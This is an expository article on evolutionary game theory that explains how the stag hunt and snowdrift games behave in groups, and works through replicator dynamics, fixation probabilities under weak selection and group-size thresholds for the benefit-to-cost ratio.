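# Stag hunt and snowdrift games in groups: when weak selection favours cooperation

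## The stag hunt and the snowdrift game in pairs and in groups

The stag hunt and the snowdrift game are models of cooperation. In both, each player either cooperates, which costs something and helps to bring about a benefit, or defects, which costs nothing. The games differ in how many cooperators the benefit requires. A stag hunt succeeds only if enough hunters take part, and in its strictest form only if all of them do, whereas a single driver with a shovel can clear a snowdrift. Evolutionary game theorists treat the two choices as traits that spread through a population by reproduction or imitation. Which trait becomes common depends on the benefit and cost of cooperating, the number of players in each game and how strongly the game affects an individual's success.

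### Two hunters

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Men hunting a deer know that each must stay at his post, but a man who sees a hare pass within reach will run after it. Rousseau gave no payoffs, but Skyrms (2001) supplied some in *The Stag Hunt*. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does the same and nothing if he hunts stag alone.

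Only differences between payoffs affect the choice, so one can subtract the hare's payoff of 3 from every entry. Giving up the hare then becomes a cost of hunting stag. The benefit is b, and each cooperator gives up a fixed amount e, the individual cost, which is smaller than b. In Skyrms's example, b = 4 and e = 3.

| A player's payoff in the stag hunt | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
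|---|---|---|
| Cooperates (hunts stag) | b − e | −e |
| Defects (hunts hare) | 0 | 0 |

The best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt stag, because b − e is more than 0, and the best reply to a hare hunter is to hunt hare, because −e is less than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, in which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players earn more when they hunt stag together, but hunting hare carries no risk. With Skyrms's original numbers, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that the other player hunts stag is above e/b, which is 75 per cent with these numbers.

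### Two drivers

In the snowdrift game, a drift blocks the road between two drivers who are going home in opposite directions. Each can shovel or stay in the car. In *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2007), getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road costs c in total. Two shovellers bear c/2 each, and a lone shoveller bears all of c. Many authors use c for the cost in both games, but here e is the cost to each cooperator in the stag hunt, however many others cooperate, and c is the total cost of clearing the road. Biologists also call the snowdrift game hawk–dove, and political scientists call it chicken.

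| A player's payoff in the snowdrift game | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates (shovels) | b − c/2 | b − c |
| Defects (stays in the car) | b | 0 |

If b is larger than c, a driver's best reply is to shovel when the other stays put, since b − c is better than being stuck, and to stay put when the other shovels. The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one driver shovels and the other stays put. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other shovels.

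In a large population whose members meet at random and don't know in advance who will shovel, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. The population therefore settles at a mixture in which a share 1 − c/(2b − c) cooperates (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*). With b = 4 and c = 3, that share is 40 per cent and the average payoff is 1.6, against 2.5 if everybody shovelled. If c lies between b and 2b, a lone shoveller does worse than if nobody shovelled, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does.

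In the donation game, the simplest prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. Switching to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by exactly that cost, whatever the other player does, a property called "equal gains from switching" (*Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, 2024). In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, the value of cooperating depends on what the other player does. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) distinguishes the three games by the players' motives. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has reason both to exploit a cooperator (greed) and to avoid being exploited (fear), while only fear applies in the stag hunt and only greed in the snowdrift game.

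### Groups of d players

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project fails if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people cannot. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with many players, in which the problem of trust multiplies. If each other member cooperates independently with probability 0.9, a cooperator in a pair has a 90 per cent chance of getting the benefit. In a group of ten, all nine others must cooperate, which has probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent.

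In the strict stag hunt with d players, every member must cooperate to produce the benefit b. A cooperator earns b − e if all the others cooperate and −e otherwise. A defector always earns 0, because a single defection makes the hunt fail.

Researchers also use the name "stag hunt" more loosely. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, start from lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Some drive the prey from the sides while others lie in wait in the centre, a method that fails with two animals, works with three and works better with four. In their model, the threshold number of cooperators can be smaller than the group, and the benefit grows with each cooperator beyond it. The model therefore covers "three in a boat, two must row", where a third rower is free to rest. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* separately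 describes a game with a threshold and a constant benefit, the "Fixed Stag Hunt". The strict stag hunt is that game with a threshold equal to the group size.

In the group snowdrift game, at the other extreme, one cooperator is enough for everyone to benefit. Zheng and colleagues give the examples of a bridge, school or road in a small remote community, which everyone can use but only the willing pay for, and a student common room that somebody has to clean. If j members cooperate, each of them earns b − c/j and each defector earns b. If nobody cooperates, everyone earns 0.

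The group snowdrift game does not reduce to pairwise games, as *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) points out, because the cost c/j is nonlinear in j. A second shoveller saves the first c/2, a third saves each of the other two c/6, and a fourth saves each of the other three c/12. In a set of separate two-player games, every additional cooperating partner would change a player's payoff by the same amount. The stag hunt in groups of three or more does not reduce to pairwise games either, because its benefit jumps from nothing to b with the last cooperator.

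### The gain from switching

Only the gains from switching matter for selection in these games. In a group of d players, the gain from switching g_k is a player's payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting when k of the other d − 1 members cooperate. There are d such gains, from g_0 (nobody else cooperates) to g_(d−1) (everybody else does).

In the stag hunt, a cooperator always loses e and gains b only when all the others cooperate, so every entry is −e except the last, which is b − e. In the snowdrift game, a player whose groupmates all defect gets b − c by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so g_0 = b − c. If k ≥ 1 others cooperate, the player gets b either way and cooperating only adds a share of the cost, so g_k = −c/(k + 1). The table below gives the lists for groups of three, with b = 4 and e = c = 3 in the numerical columns.

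| Other cooperators (k) | Stag hunt | Example | Snowdrift game | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −e | −3 | b − c | 1 |
| 1 | −e | −3 | −c/2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | b − e | 1 | −c/3 | −1 |

The stag hunt's list runs from negative to positive. A member gains by cooperating only if enough others cooperate, which makes it a coordination problem. The snowdrift game's list runs from positive to negative. A member gains by cooperating only if nobody else does, so each would rather leave the work to someone else, which makes it a free-riding problem. The loss from joining in shrinks as more people shovel, from 1.5 to 1 in the example, but it never becomes a gain.

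These obstacles arise at different stages of a population's evolution. In a stag hunt, full cooperation is stable once established but hard to reach. The introduction to *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* distinguishes altruism, where the problem is stability, from coordinated behaviour of this sort, where the problem is how it evolves in the first place. In a snowdrift game, cooperation starts easily because a lone shoveller does better than the defectors around it, but cooperators lose this advantage as they become common.

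### Reading equilibria from the signs

To turn the list into a prediction, theorists usually begin with the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for a very large population. Let x be the share of cooperators. Groups form at random, players earn their average payoffs, and the strategy that earns more grows at the expense of the other. In symbols,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x),

where g(x) is the average gain from switching. To compute it, weight each g_k by the probability that exactly k of the d − 1 other members cooperate when each does so with probability x:

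g(x) = sum over k of [(d − 1)! / (k! (d − 1 − k)!)] x^k (1 − x)^(d−1−k) g_k.

Cooperation spreads where g(x) is positive and declines where it is negative. A mixed population does not change where g(x) = 0. The mixture is stable if g changes from positive to negative there as x increases, because selection then reverses small departures from it, and unstable if g changes from negative to positive.

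Those points can be hard to find because g is a polynomial of degree up to d − 1, and for groups of more than five players there is in general no formula for its roots. Earlier authors worked through particular games with long algebra or by computer. In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) noticed that g is a polynomial in Bernstein form, a well-studied type whose shape follows that of its sequence of coefficients. They proved that the signs of the coefficients g_k determine much of the answer.

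A population of defectors is stable exactly when the first nonzero entry in the list is negative, and a population of cooperators is stable exactly when the last nonzero entry is positive. The number of mixed equilibria, counting a double root twice, equals the number of sign changes along the list or is smaller by an even number. There is therefore no mixed equilibrium if the sign never changes, and exactly one if it changes once. If that change is from negative to positive, the mixed equilibrium is unstable and both uniform populations are stable. If it is from positive to negative, the mixed equilibrium is stable and both uniform populations are unstable.

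Qualitatively, the dynamics are the same in groups of any size as in pairs. In the strict stag hunt, a population moves to full cooperation or full defection, depending on which side of the unstable mixture it starts. In the snowdrift game, it moves to the stable mixture from any starting mix. Peña and colleagues showed that this holds for any pattern of positive costs, provided that b exceeds the cost to a lone cooperator in the snowdrift game and to each member of a fully cooperating group in the stag hunt.

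The mixture at which the average gain is zero depends on group size. For the stag hunt the averaging formula reduces to g(x) = b x^(d−1) − e, because a cooperator gets b only if all d − 1 others cooperate. If b = 4 and e = 3, the dividing line is at 75 per cent cooperators in pairs and 87 per cent in groups of three. For the three-player snowdrift game with c = 3, the average gain is 1 − 5x + 3x², which is zero at about 23 per cent cooperators, down from 40 per cent in pairs. Larger groups therefore make cooperation harder to establish in the stag hunt and rarer in the snowdrift game.

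When the gains from cooperating change sign twice, their signs alone no longer determine the outcome. Peña and Nöldeke give a three-player example in which the gains are 1, −1/4 and 1/2 when zero, one and two groupmates cooperate. A player who knows that exactly one groupmate will cooperate does better to defect, but the average gain, 1 − 2.5x + 2x², is positive for every fraction x of cooperators, so cooperation takes over completely. Games whose threshold lies between one cooperator and the whole group also have two sign changes, from negative to positive and back.

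### What makes a game a cooperative dilemma

Researchers have disagreed about which games count as dilemmas and about what counts as cooperation in games with more than two players. Peña and Nöldeke call an action cooperative if everyone is better off when all choose it than when nobody does, and if a player who switches to it never lowers any co-player's payoff and sometimes raises it. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population uses it. The social optimum is the probability of cooperating that gives the highest average payoff when everyone adopts it. They call a game a social dilemma if it has an evolutionarily stable strategy that differs from the social optimum, and a cooperative dilemma if it also has a cooperative action.

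Both group games fit these definitions. A game is a multiplayer stag hunt if its list of gains changes sign once, from negative to positive, and a multiplayer snowdrift game if the list changes sign once, from positive to negative.

Peña and Nöldeke then proved that a stable equilibrium of a cooperative dilemma has less cooperation than the social optimum, except where full cooperation is both stable and optimal. To see why it cannot have more, suppose a population at equilibrium cooperated more often than the optimum. By the definition of equilibrium, a member who dropped to the optimal rate would gain nothing. But this member would earn at least the optimal payoff, because it would act as in the optimal population while the others cooperated more, and extra cooperation by others never hurts. Everyone who kept to the equilibrium rate must therefore also earn at least the optimal payoff,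 which contradicts the assumption that the optimum is the single best rate.

The argument holds only if cooperation never harms any individual co-player. Peña and Nöldeke found that the result fails if switching to cooperation is only required to raise the co-players' total payoff.

The strict stag hunt has one stable state with no cooperation and another that is optimal. The snowdrift game's only stable state is a mixture of cooperators and defectors, in which cooperation falls far short of the optimum. In the three-player example, the group earns 3b − c = 9 whenever at least one member shovels, however many do. A higher share of shovellers therefore raises the average payoff only by making groups without one rarer. At the equilibrium share of 23 per cent, about 45 per cent of groups have no shoveller, and the average payoff is 1.64, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

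### Finite populations and weak selection

The replicator dynamics do not name a winner in either game. A stag hunt ends where its starting point sends it, and a snowdrift game ends in a mixture. Real populations are finite, however, and chance plays a part in them. Take N individuals, from whom chance picks d for each game. In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, two individuals then meet, and one replaces the other's strategy with its own with probability

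1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the difference is its own payoff minus the other's, and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the rule is a coin toss. At large β the better strategy almost always wins. Selection is weak when β is so small that payoffs barely tilt the coin: with β = 0.01 and a payoff advantage of 1, the probability is 0.5025.

Theorists like the weak-selection limit because it often yields exact conditions for cooperation in cases where stronger selection can only be simulated. However, according to *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012), experiments with human subjects are evidence against very weak selection, so conditions derived in this limit need checking before being applied to people.

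In a finite population without mutation, one strategy always takes over eventually, an outcome called fixation. Chance causes this even in a snowdrift game, though the population may first stay near the stable mixture of cooperators and defectors for a long time. If payoffs have no effect, a single mutant in a population of N takes over with probability 1/N, because each individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population. Let ρC be the fixation probability of a single cooperator among defectors, and ρD that of a single defector among cooperators.

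Selection favours cooperation when ρC is larger than ρD. Suppose mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. The population is then uniform nearly all the time, and occasionally a mutant's strategy takes over. The population leaves full defection at a rate proportional to ρC and full cooperation at a rate proportional to ρD, so it spends a fraction ρC/(ρC + ρD) of the time cooperating, which is more than half when ρC is larger than ρD. Skyrms reports that in the two-player stag hunt, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare when chance variation is small. Under weak selection the split is much closer to even, because both probabilities stay close to 1/N, but which strategy is more common still depends on the payoffs.

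The signs of the gains are not enough to determine that direction, because the sizes of the gains and the number of players they are spread over also matter. A stag hunt with b = 4 and e = 3 has the same signs as one with b = 100 and e = 1, but a defector is at a much greater disadvantage against cooperators in the second. For which benefits, costs and group sizes is ρC larger than ρD in each of the two games?

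## How the favoured strategy is calculated under weak selection

In a large population under weak selection, ρC exceeds ρD when the gains from switching, g_0 to g_(d−1), add up to more than zero, with each gain weighted equally regardless of the number of cooperating groupmates. Two other sums, which weight the gains unequally, determine whether a lone cooperator and a lone defector, respectively, take over more often than a mutant whose strategy makes no difference. All three conditions follow from a model of birth and death in a population of fixed size, which the statistician P. A. P. Moran published in 1958 and game theorists later adapted.

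### One step of the Moran process

Suppose that j of the N individuals cooperate. Everyone plays in random groups of d, and an individual's payoff is its average over all the groups it could join. Its d − 1 groupmates are drawn from the N − 1 others, of whom j − 1 cooperate if it is a cooperator and j if it is a defector. Because the groupmates are drawn without replacement, the number who cooperate follows the hypergeometric distribution. Payoffs are averages, so the population need not divide evenly into groups. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013) point out in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* that d only has to be no larger than N.

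Payoff then determines fitness, an individual's weight in the competition to reproduce:

fitness = exp(w × average payoff),

where w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 everyone has a fitness of 1. At w = 0.01, an individual with a payoff advantage of 1 over a rival is about 1 per cent more likely to reproduce.

In each step, one individual reproduces and one dies. The probability of reproducing is proportional to fitness, while every individual is equally likely to die. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy and replaces the dead individual, so N stays constant. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also interpret the step as learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy, picks a teacher with probability proportional to fitness and imitates that teacher.

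The number of cooperators rises by one when a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies. It falls by one in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. Writing f_C and f_D for the fitness of cooperators and defectors, the probabilities of a rise and a fall are

T⁺ = [j f_C / (j f_C + (N − j) f_D)] × (N − j)/N

T⁻ = [(N − j) f_D / (j f_C + (N − j) f_D)] × j/N.

Let Δ(j) be the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors when j individuals cooperate. Dividing T⁻ by T⁺ cancels everything except the fitnesses:

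T⁻/T⁺ = f_D/f_C = exp(−wΔ(j)).

Many authors use the linear rule 1 − w + w × payoff for fitness instead. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) shows that under weak selection this gives almost the same ratio, about 1 − wΔ(j). The imitation rule of Pacheco and colleagues gives exactly the exponential ratio, with β in place of w, and so the same fixation probabilities.

### From single steps to a takeover

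Let φ_j be the probability that cooperators eventually take over, starting from j of them. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. From any mixed state the next change is either up or down, so φ_j is an average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1), weighted by T⁺ and T⁻. Rearranging that average gives

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = exp(−wΔ(j)) × (φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Each additional cooperator therefore raises the probability of a takeover by the previous increase times a known factor. The increase from zero cooperators to one is ρC. The increase from N − 1 to N is the probability that a lone defector displaces all the cooperators, which is ρD. Multiplying the factors in between gives

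ρD/ρC = exp(−w[Δ(1) + Δ(2) + ... + Δ(N−1)]).

So ρC exceeds ρD exactly when cooperation's advantage, summed over every possible number of cooperators, is positive. With exponential fitness, this condition holds without approximation at any intensity of selection.

Finding ρC itself takes one more fact: the N increases must add up to 1. Hence

ρC = 1 / (1 + sum over m from 1 to N − 1 of exp(−w[Δ(1) + ... + Δ(m)])).

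If Nw is much smaller than 1, one can replace each exponential by its first-order approximation, exp(−y) ≈ 1 − y. The formula becomes

ρC ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × sum over m of [Δ(1) + ... + Δ(m)].

The advantage Δ(1) appears in all N − 1 of these bracketed sums, Δ(2) in N − 2 of them, and Δ(j) in N − j. Collecting terms, and using the ratio above for ρD,

ρC ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) × sum over j of (N − j)Δ(j)

ρD ≈ 1/N − (w/N²) × sum over j of jΔ(j).

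A mutant's chance of taking over thus depends mostly on how its strategy fares while rare, whether it cooperates or defects. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain these weights by counting steps. Starting from one neutral mutant, the process spends N/j steps on average in the state with j mutants. In most of those steps the number of mutants stays the same, because a resident replaces a resident or a mutant replaces a mutant. The number changes in only a fraction 2j(N − j)/N² of them, so payoffs matter in 2(N − j)/N steps on average.

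In a population of ten, the process spends an average of ten steps with one mutant, and the number of mutants changes in 1.8 of them. It spends an average of 1.1 steps with nine mutants, and the number changes in 0.2 of them.

### Three conditions for a large population

When N is large, Δ(j) is very close to g(x), the average gain from switching at cooperator share x = j/N, and the sums over j become averages over x from 0 to 1. The condition ρC > ρD weights all values of x equally, ρC > 1/N weights them by 1 − x, and ρD < 1/N weights them by x.

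| Condition | Weight at cooperator share x | Sum that must be positive |
|---|---|---|
| ρC > ρD | 1 | g_0 + g_1 + ... + g_(d−1) |
| ρC > 1/N | 1 − x | d g_0 + (d − 1) g_1 + ... + 1 g_(d−1) |
| ρD < 1/N | x | 1 g_0 + 2 g_1 + ... + d g_(d−1) |

The weights in the top row are equal because differences in how common each group is cancel when averaged over all x. At any given x, some groups are much more common than others. If half the population cooperates, a player with two groupmates has one cooperating groupmate half the time, none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time. At 10 per cent cooperators most groupmates defect, and at 90 per cent most cooperate.

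To see why they cancel exactly, suppose we draw x uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each of the d − 1 groupmates draws a number in the same way and cooperates if it is below x. Each then cooperates with probability x, as the model requires, and exactly k of them cooperate when x is the (k + 1)th smallest of the d numbers. All d numbers come from the same distribution, so x is equally likely to hold any place in the order, and every k has probability 1/d. This means that the d Bernstein polynomials, which Peña and colleagues used to count equilibria, all have the same area under their curves.

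The same picture gives the unequal weights. On average, d random points divide the interval into d + 1 equal parts, so the (k + 1)th smallest point lies at (k + 1)/(d + 1) on average. Weighting by x therefore multiplies 1/d by (k + 1)/(d + 1), and weighting by 1 − x multiplies it by (d − k)/(d + 1). Putting these weights into the formulas for the two fixation probabilities gives

ρC ≈ 1/N + w × [sum over k of (d − k)g_k] / [d(d + 1)]

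ρD ≈ 1/N − w × [sum over k of (k + 1)g_k] / [d(d + 1)].

The weights d − k and k + 1 always add up to d + 1, so the plain sum must be positive if ρC is above 1/N and ρD is below it. This agrees with ρC being larger than ρD in that case. If both probabilities are above 1/N, or both are below it, the plain sum is needed to tell which is larger.

### Risk dominance and the one-third law

In a two-player game the three conditions are g_0 + g_1 > 0, 2g_0 + g_1 > 0 and g_0 + 2g_1 > 0. In the stag hunt, g_0 is negative and g_1 is positive, so an unstable mixture at x* separates full defection from full cooperation. The conditions are then equivalent to x* being below one half, one third and two thirds, respectively.

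The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already named the first of these risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. In Skyrms's example, that strategy is hunting hare. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory nevertheless recommended the equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff, when there is one, but in 1995 Harsanyi abandoned that recommendation in favour of risk dominance.

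Evolutionary models give the same criterion without assuming that players reason about risk. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied players who move towards the better reply, apart from rare mutations, and found that the population plays the risk-dominant strategy most of the time. According to Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, researchers later found the same condition for two-player games in many random processes, at any intensity of selection and any mutation rate.

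Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) introduced the comparison of ρC with 1/N in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. They asked whether one player of tit-for-tat, who cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, could take over a population that always defects. In an infinite population it cannot, because a rare reciprocator earns less than the defectors around it. In a finite population, chance may carry the reciprocators past the unstable mixture x*. They proved that under weak selection a mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one when x* is below one third, a result known as the one-third law. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, tit-for-tat meets this condition in a large population if the game lasts more than three rounds on average.

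They also proposed a stricter definition of evolutionary stability. A resident strategy is stable in a finite population if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and its chance of taking over is below 1/N, so ρD < 1/N is one of the two conditions for cooperation to be stable once everyone cooperates.

The number one third is the average value of x under the weight 1 − x. Ohtsuki and colleagues describe this as an individual on the path of an invasion meeting residents twice as often as mutants. In a two-player game g(x) is a straight line, so its weighted average is its value at x = 1/3, and the sign of g(1/3) determines whether selection favours the invasion. Ohtsuki and colleagues pointed out that an experimenter could therefore measure a trait's fitness at one frequency, instead of repeating an invasion about as many times as there are individuals in the population.

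The earlier stag hunt, with b = 4 and e = 3, has its dividing line at 75 per cent, so it fails all three tests. Raising b to 7 moves the line to 43 per cent. Now ρC is larger than ρD, so selection favours hunting stag, but a lone stag hunter is still less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters is even less likely to take over.

With three or more players, g(x) is generally a curve, and the location of the unstable mixture no longer determines whether ρC exceeds 1/N. Two invented three-player games, with gains −1, 0, 4 and −4, 3, 4, show this. In both, the average gain is zero at exactly one third cooperators, negative below and positive above. But the weighted sum 3g_0 + 2g_1 + g_2 is 1 in the first game and −2 in the second, so ρC is above 1/N in the first and below it in the second. Ohtsuki and colleagues had given a more general test in an appendix.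 For payoffs that depend on x in any way, ρC exceeds 1/N when the average of g(x), weighted by 1 − x, is positive.

### Too many cooks

Gokhale (2025), in *Multiplayer Evolutionary Games*, sets an exercise about three people and a cake. If two of them cook, the cake is perfect. If all three cook, it is worth half as much, and if only one cooks, there is no cake. Everyone eats, but only the cooks bear the cost of baking. Suppose a perfect cake is worth 5 to each person and the cost is 1 per cook.

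| Groupmates who bake (k) | Payoff from baking | Payoff from not baking | Gain g_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5 | −3.5 |

In an infinite population the average gain is −1 + 10x − 12.5x². It is negative when fewer than 12 per cent of people bake, positive between 12 and 68 per cent, and negative again above that. Rare bakers die out, while a population with enough bakers settles at 68 per cent.

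For a finite population the three sums are

- g_0 + g_1 + g_2 = −1 + 4 − 3.5 = −0.5, so ρC is smaller than ρD;
- 3g_0 + 2g_1 + g_2 = −3 + 8 − 3.5 = 1.5, so ρC is larger than 1/N;
- g_0 + 2g_1 + 3g_2 = −1 + 8 − 10.5 = −3.5, so ρD is also larger than 1/N.

A lone baker loses at first, but the gain that comes with a second baker outweighs that loss, so it has a better than neutral chance of taking over. A lone non-baker has an even better chance. In a population of 1,000 with w = 0.0001, ρC is about 0.00101 and ρD about 0.00103. With rare mutations, the population therefore consists entirely of bakers about 49.6 per cent of the time, so selection slightly favours not baking.

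If a perfect cake is worth b, the three sums are b/2 − 3, 3b/2 − 6 and b/2 − 6. A lone baker takes over more often than a neutral mutant would (ρC > 1/N) once b exceeds 4. Baking becomes the more common strategy only when b exceeds 6, and bakers resist a lone non-baker (ρD < 1/N) only when b exceeds 12. When b is between 4 and 12, a lone mutant of either strategy takes over more often than a neutral one would. At b = 5, "selection favours cooperation" may therefore mean only that ρC is above 1/N, since the population still spends more of its time without bakers.

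The conditions can also disagree in the opposite direction. In the stag hunt with b = 7, for example, neither strategy replaces the other as often as a neutral mutant would. Both fixation probabilities tend to be high when each strategy does well while rare, and low when each does well while common.

### Proofs for groups of any size

In *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, Kurokawa and Ihara (2009) were the first to extend the analysis from pairs to groups. They were motivated by the argument that direct reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped them, cannot explain how cooperation emerges in large groups. Their condition for ρC > ρD uses the plain sum, and their condition for ρC > 1/N uses the sum with weights d − k.

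Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, then derived versions of both conditions for populations of any size. In terms of the gains, ρC exceeds ρD exactly when

N × (g_0 + ... + g_(d−1)) > d × (payoff when the whole group cooperates − payoff when the whole group defects).

The right-hand side arises because nobody can be their own groupmate, so a cooperator always has one fewer potential cooperating partner than a defector. As N grows, the right-hand side stays fixed while the left grows in proportion to N, so in large populations the sum alone determines which strategy is favoured. In small populations, the right-hand side can reverse the outcome.

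With exponential fitness, their condition for ρC > ρD holds at any intensity of selection, but their condition for ρC > 1/N holds only under weak selection. They noted that the weights d − k make the early phase of an invasion matter most, and that neither condition implies the other in general.

These derivations assume that the number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time. In many species a whole generation reproduces and dies together, so the number can change by more than one. To handle this case, Lessard (2011), in *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, traced the ancestry of a sample of individuals backwards in time and calculated how long, on average, k + 1 of them share the original mutant as an ancestor while the rest do not.

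The weights d − k apply to every model that meets two requirements. In the absence of selection, all individuals must have the same prospects of leaving offspring. In a large population, the chance that three random individuals share a parent must also be negligible compared with the chance that two do. Geneticists call the resulting family tree, in which lineages merge two at a time, the Kingman coalescent. Lessard's theorem concerns ρC > 1/N, but exchanging the names of the strategies gives the weights k + 1 for ρD, and subtracting one formula from the other gives the unweighted sum for comparing ρC with ρD. All three conditions therefore hold for the same class of models.

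Payoffs affect the outcome in the same direction in all these models, but more strongly in some than in others. In the Wright–Fisher model, where a new generation replaces the whole population at once, the first-order effect of selection on ρC is twice as large as in the Moran process at the same intensity. The theorem does not cover populations in which a few parents occasionally produce a large share of the next generation, a pattern that Lessard considers unlikely in most real situations.

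Wu and colleagues proved that, in a game with any number of players, ρC either rises steadily, falls steadily, or rises to a single peak and then falls as selection becomes stronger. The slope of ρC as a function of w has the same sign as a quantity that can only decrease as w increases, so once ρC begins to fall it keeps falling. If the sum of (d − k)g_k is negative in a large population, ρC is therefore below 1/N under weak selection, and stronger selection cannot raise it above 1/N. If the sum is positive, ρC is above 1/N under weak selection but may drop below it when selection is stronger.

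They also calculated how long a takeover lasts. A neutral mutant that succeeds needs N(N − 1) steps on average, but an advantageous mutant can take longer under weak selection. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the mutant never does worse than the residents and its advantage shrinks as it spreads. With ten individuals, the delay in their example grows as the number of players rises from two to four to eight. Such delays matter for the long-run comparison of ρC with ρD, which assumes that each takeover finishes before the next mutation appears.

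When mutations are frequent, the population is seldom uniform, so one has to compare the average shares of the two strategies instead of their fixation probabilities. For pairs, the condition on those shares under weak selection contains a single number that depends on the population's structure, mutation rate and updating rule. Wu and colleagues proved that for d players it contains d − 1 such numbers. These numbers all equal 1 when individuals mix freely, mutations are rare and strategies spread by the Moran process, and the condition then uses the plain sum of the gains again.

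## The group stag hunt: a benefit that needs every member

In the strict stag hunt, where the threshold M equals the group size d, a player gains b − e by cooperating if all d − 1 groupmates cooperate and loses e otherwise.

### The dividing line in a large population

With the average gain b x^(d−1) − e, the replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b x^(d−1) − e).

The last bracket is zero at

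x* = (e/b)^(1/(d−1)).

The bracket is negative below x* and positive above it, so x* is an unstable equilibrium. A population that starts below x* moves to full defection, and one that starts above it moves to full cooperation. With d = 5 and b/e = 6, x* is about 0.64, so a population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators ends with none, while one that starts with 70 per cent ends with only cooperators.

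The barrier exists because cooperators give up e even when the hunt fails. Peña and colleagues also treat a variant, which economists had studied, where cooperators give up e only if their group reaches its threshold. In the strict game this changes every gain of −e to 0 and leaves the last gain at b − e. The average gain is then (b − e)x^(d−1), which is positive at any share of cooperators above zero, so cooperation spreads from any such share.

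### Three thresholds for b/e

The benefit b appears only in the last of the d gains, while −e appears in all of them, so the three weak-selection sums for a large population are easy to evaluate.

- For a lone cooperator to take over more often than a neutral mutant (ρC > 1/N), the weights are d, d − 1 and so on down to 1. The benefit has weight 1 and the costs have a total weight of d(d + 1)/2, so b/e must exceed d(d + 1)/2.
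- For cooperation to be favoured (ρC > ρD), all weights are 1. The sum is b − de, so b/e must exceed d.
- For a lone defector to take over less often than a neutral mutant (ρD < 1/N), the weights run from 1 up to d. The benefit has weight d and the costs again have a total weight of d(d + 1)/2, so b/e must exceed (d + 1)/2.

Kroumi and Lessard (2022), in *Average abundancy of cooperation in multi-player games with random payoffs*, study a model with mutation and fluctuating payoffs, and obtain the middle condition in the special case where mutations are rare and payoffs are constant. The table lists the smallest b/e that meets each condition. Its last column gives the b/e above which x* falls below one half.

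| Group size d | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD | ρD < 1/N | x* < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 5.5 | 512 |

In groups of five, the benefit b must exceed 15 times the cost e for a lone cooperator to have a better than neutral chance of taking over, but only 3 times e for cooperators to resist a lone defector. The ratio between these two thresholds is always the group size, d. In each case, b must exceed e when multiplied by the probability that a cooperator's groupmates all cooperate, averaged over the course of a takeover. Selection acts on a lone cooperator's lineage mostly while cooperators are rare, so the average gives those stages more weight and equals 2/[d(d + 1)], or 1/15 in groups of five. Selection acts on a lone defector's lineage mostly while cooperators are common, and the average is then 2/(d + 1), or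 1/3. If all shares of cooperators count equally, the average is 1/d, or 1/5, so b must exceed 5e.

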